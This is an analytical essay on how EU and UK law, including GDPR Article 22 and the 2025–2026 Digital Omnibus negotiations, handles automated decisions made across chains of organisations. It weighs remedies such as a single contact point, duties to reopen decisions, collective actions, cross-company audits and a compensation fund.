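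The change makes it harder to get an automated refusal declared unlawful but may make it easier to contest. In the EU, the Article 22(3) safeguards apply only when a decision falls under an exception, whereas the UK's apply to significant automated decisions generally. UK law also requires controllers to give people information about significant automated decisions taken about them, so a refused applicant should learn that the decision was automated. However, the UK rules give no protection once a human is meaningfully involved, and the human intervention is still "on the part of the controller".

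| Law | Covers partly automated decisions? | Reaches beyond one organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for listed high-risk systems | No, only the deployer that took the decision |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, if software took or supported the decision | Partly, to intermediaries that supply workers |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, if the assessment involved automated processing | No, but a lender must identify the database it consulted |
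| Digital Services Act | Yes, however the platform decided | No, though an independent body can examine the dispute |
| Product Liability Directive | Does not depend on a decision | Yes, but not for purely financial loss |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | No | No |

The EU's newer laws have mostly moved away from the word "solely". This makes them similar to the French law of 1978, which let people contest the reasoning behind automated results even when a human had made the decision. None of them lets someone challenge a whole chain of decisions at once.

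### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed amending Article 22 on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would revise several EU data laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a final text before anything changes.

The Commission's version of Article 22 removes the opening reference to a right. It would allow a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to be based solely on automated processing "only where" the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. However, "only where" still forbids every other case, even though the new wording sounds more permissive. Removing the reference to a right would also weaken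 the case for reading Article 22 as a right that people must invoke.

The change to the contract exception matters more. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, the letting platform would struggle to explain why it needs software to refuse people when its employees could do so. Under the proposed text, the fact that employees could do it would not decide the matter. A landlord has to choose between applicants before signing a lease, so the platform could argue that refusing some of them is necessary for the contract, whether an employee or software does it.

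People refused in this way would still have the rights in Article 22(3), but they could no longer argue that the platform should not have automated the decision. The Commission also kept the phrase "a data controller", which leaves open whether a credit agency can rely on a contract between the applicant and a landlord. If it can, the wider exception would also help suppliers.

### The Council's version

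The EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. Meanwhile, the Council's presidency, the member state that chairs its meetings, was drafting compromises. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure, and EDRi welcomed its removal.

The second draft restored an amendment in a milder form. The accompanying note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), says the text "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and the reference to a person's right. The three exceptions stay as they are in the GDPR. The presidency moved the Commission's point about contracts to recital 38, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be made without software. A note of 11 June, the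 Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no change to either provision.

This compromise drew criticism from the other side. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary on the wider package, complains that much of the reform had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance, and correctly notes that recitals do not have the force of articles. Recital 38 could still have a considerable effect. The CJEU used recital 71 to interpret "decision" broadly in SCHUFA, and a company could ask a court to use recital 38 to interpret "necessary" just as broadly. The amendment would then help companies in much the same way as the Commission's, though the result would be less certain.

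The member states' ambassadors agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), after failing to agree two weeks earlier. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes two late changes, neither of which concerned automated decisions. One strengthened the protection of trade secrets, and the other called for a report on whether the GDPR's duties are proportionate for small companies.

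Negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has a position, and in late October it had none. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which the privacy organisation noyb analysed for its *Ranking* of who in Parliament defends privacy. Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy. This rating is a campaign group's judgment of its opponents, but the number of amendments suggests that Parliament's text could differ a good deal from the Council's.

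The Commission's proposal and the Council's drafts from April to June keep the two main limits of Article 22. They retain the word "solely", so a decision with meaningful human involvement would remain outside the article, and they retain human intervention "on the part of the controller". The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft mandate of 22 June, renumbers the safeguards but still assigns them to a single controller. Governments and campaigners have been arguing about when a single company may automate a single decision.

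### Whose data are personal

Another part of the Omnibus would affect chains of systems more directly. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient can.

Suppose a fraud-screening company rates mobile phones by their device numbers without knowing who owns them. It warns the platform about one phone, and the platform matches the number to the applicant. Under the Commission's proposed text, the screening company could argue that it never held personal data. If that argument succeeded, the applicant would have no right to see or correct the rating, and Article 22 would not apply to the company, even though the platform had used its warning to refuse the applicant. EDRi (2026) argues that a test focused on each company would weaken the present standard, which has to cover people identified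 by linking separate sets of data.

The Council rejected this change. Its June draft instead adds an article on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes. Under that draft, a company that passes coded data to someone who may be able to identify the person counts as processing data about an identifiable person. The GDPR would therefore probably still apply to the screening company when it sends its warning.

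Accounts differ on how much the final mandate changes. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data, while Rijo describes the outcome as a relative definition, which depends on who holds the data. The difference matters to anyone trying to trace an upstream system, because people have GDPR rights against a supplier only if the supplier's data is personal.

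### Limits on access requests

The Omnibus would also give companies more grounds to refuse the access requests that people use to reconstruct a chain. A company can already refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Under the Commission's proposal, it could also refuse when people abuse their right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data", and it would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive.

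An applicant who wants to find and correct a false fraud flag is plainly protecting their data. A request for the same file is easier to challenge if the applicant wants to support a claim for 1,800 euros in compensation, as is a request from a worker who wants evidence for a pay dispute. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the proposal weakens employees' data rights. Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers, which a company in Uber's position could have called an abuse under the proposal.

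Companies have a real complaint, since some people send requests mainly to provoke a mistake they can sue over. The Council's June draft deals with this more narrowly, by letting a company refuse a request if it can demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. Some governments wanted a lower standard of proof. In its June note, the presidency warned that a lower standard would affect people's rights, lead to different practices across the EU and cause more disputes over refusals, but it still offered governments that option.

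The applicant who writes to six companies sends each one request, so repetition should not count against them under either version. But a wrongful refusal anywhere along the chain can stop the search. If the platform refuses to name its suppliers, the applicant doesn't know where to send the next letters and has to complain to the regulator. Unlike the Commission's proposal, the Council's drafts would also let a regulator turn away complaints made with an abusive intention.

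The Commission would also excuse some companies from giving people privacy notices when the relationship is simple and the person probably has the information already. The exemption does not cover companies that pass data to others or make decisions under Article 22, so the letting platform could not use it.

### One contact point for the whole chain

None of these texts creates a remedy for a whole chain of systems. The simplest remedy would be a new rule requiring the company that announces the outcome to accept challenges to everything that led to it. The GDPR already allows joint controllers to name a contact point. The new rule could extend this to separate controllers that exchange data for the same decision, and make it compulsory.

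In the example with risk points, the applicant would send one letter about all three mistakes. The platform would forward each complaint to the right supplier, wait for the answers and recalculate once, instead of reviewing each mistake separately. The applicant would not need to know the suppliers' names.

The platform might, however, have no power to get anything corrected. It can forward a passport to the screening company, but if the company replies that its flag is accurate, the platform can only pass on the answer. A rule making the platform the contact point would therefore have to bind the suppliers too, for example by requiring them to answer a forwarded challenge with reasons within 14 days. The platform could then treat an unanswered challenge as successful and leave the disputed result out of its calculation.

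That would work where a company has assembled the chain and has contracts with its suppliers, but it would not help the tenant whose bank froze their account by mistake, because the letting platform has no contract with the bank and may never learn of the freeze.

### A duty to reopen decisions

Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company to pass on corrections to those who received the data, but recipients don't have to reconsider what they did with the old data. The law could require them to do so. When the screening company withdrew its flag, the platform, the insurer and the phone company would each have to check whether the flag had led them to refuse the applicant and, if so, decide again.

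If such a duty let the platform consider each correction separately, the platform might confirm the refusal every time, as the three reviewers did. The duty would therefore need to make companies keep each correction on file and count it in later reviews. It should also cover scores calculated from the corrected data, such as a credit score based partly on the flag.

To reopen old decisions, however, companies would have to keep records of everyone they had refused. A platform that refuses 3,000 people a week would hold 156,000 files after a year, with income details and fraud flags for people who never became its customers. Data protection law normally requires companies to delete such files. A time limit of six or twelve months would reduce the problem, as would keeping only the inputs and the result. But people would still have to accept companies holding more data about them so that wrong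 decisions could be corrected.

The duty would also achieve less when the thing refused was scarce. An insurer can issue a policy in May that it wrongly refused in February, but the platform can't remove a tenant who has since moved into the flat. It could at most delete the refusal from the applicant's record and consider them for the next similar flat.

### Collective actions

Organisations can already bring some cases on behalf of many people. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them, and countries may let such bodies act without such authorisation. The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions lets approved bodies seek court orders and compensation for groups of consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR. The foundation now suing Uber over pay is trying to bring a collective claim where each driver's loss on a single ride would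 be too small to pursue.

Such cases suit a fault that affects many people in the same way. If the screening company's matching error led to 400 refusals, one organisation could pay an expert to examine the system, then ask a court to order a correction. It would not have to wait for 400 people to discover what had happened, and evidence about the whole group could reveal a pattern that is not visible in any single refusal.

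A collective action, however, brings together many people harmed by one organisation, whereas the difficult cases here involve one person harmed by several. Differences between its members can also make it less effective at compensating them than at stopping a fault. Some of the 400 would have had 8 points or more on accurate data even without the flag, so the platform would have refused them anyway. Others had two or three wrong results. A court can order the screening company to repair its system without distinguishing between these people, but it can hardly compensate them without doing so.

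### Audits across organisations

Regulators could look for problems that nobody has complained about. They already have the power to audit a company's processing, and authorities in different countries can investigate together. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a software vendor's blog, the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decision-making in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. The authorities will probably test whether human review is real and whether candidates can exercise their rights, according to the blog.

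Recruitment would be a good place to try an audit that follows candidates across companies. An auditor with results from several employers could tell whether the employers were all wrongly rejecting the same people, which no employer can learn from its own records. If so, the regulator could look for a shared supplier or shared data.

An auditor who followed real people from one employer to the next would have to link their applications, and would then hold a fuller profile of each person than any employer has. France adopted the predecessor of Article 22 after a scandal over a plan to link the state's files in this way. Regulators could avoid most of this problem by submitting applications from invented candidates to every system, much as researchers bought their own job adverts to study Facebook. They could change one item in an application at a time to see which systems react.

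Invented candidates have no credit history or past employers, so an audit cannot use them to test a chain that depends on real records. A fictitious identity might also set off a fraud flag. An audit gives nobody a new decision unless the regulator orders one. Its value would be in finding faults that the affected people could never have found, and a duty to reopen decisions could then apply.

### A compensation fund for interconnected systems

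The most radical proposal is a collective fund for harm caused by interconnected systems whose combined behaviour nobody can trace to a particular participant. Beckers and Teubner (2021) propose it in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*, along with rules for two other kinds of harm. When a software agent acts on its own, the person or company using it would be liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee. When humans and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the enterprise behind them would be liable as a whole.

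A compensation fund could help an applicant who lost a flat because three automated systems each delayed their papers, and who would have no good claim against any one company. Companies that run such systems would finance the fund, and it could pay applicants without deciding which company was to blame.

Road traffic law offers a precedent, since EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Those claims involve a collision, however, and the applicant who missed the flat by five hours has no similar event to point to. Most people who apply for a flat will always be disappointed, and some of them will have had a delayed email. To pay the right people, the fund would have to distinguish harm caused by interacting systems from ordinary bad luck, which is the causal question it was meant to avoid.

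A fund could cover only losses that leave evidence, such as a wrongly frozen account, and require proof that automated systems contributed but not which one. It would then cover the tenant with the missed rent payment but probably not the applicant with the slow papers. If all companies paid the same amount, they would also have less reason to be careful, so those whose systems kept appearing in successful claims would have to pay more. To identify those systems, the fund would need much of the information about chains that applicants, regulators and courts now lack.
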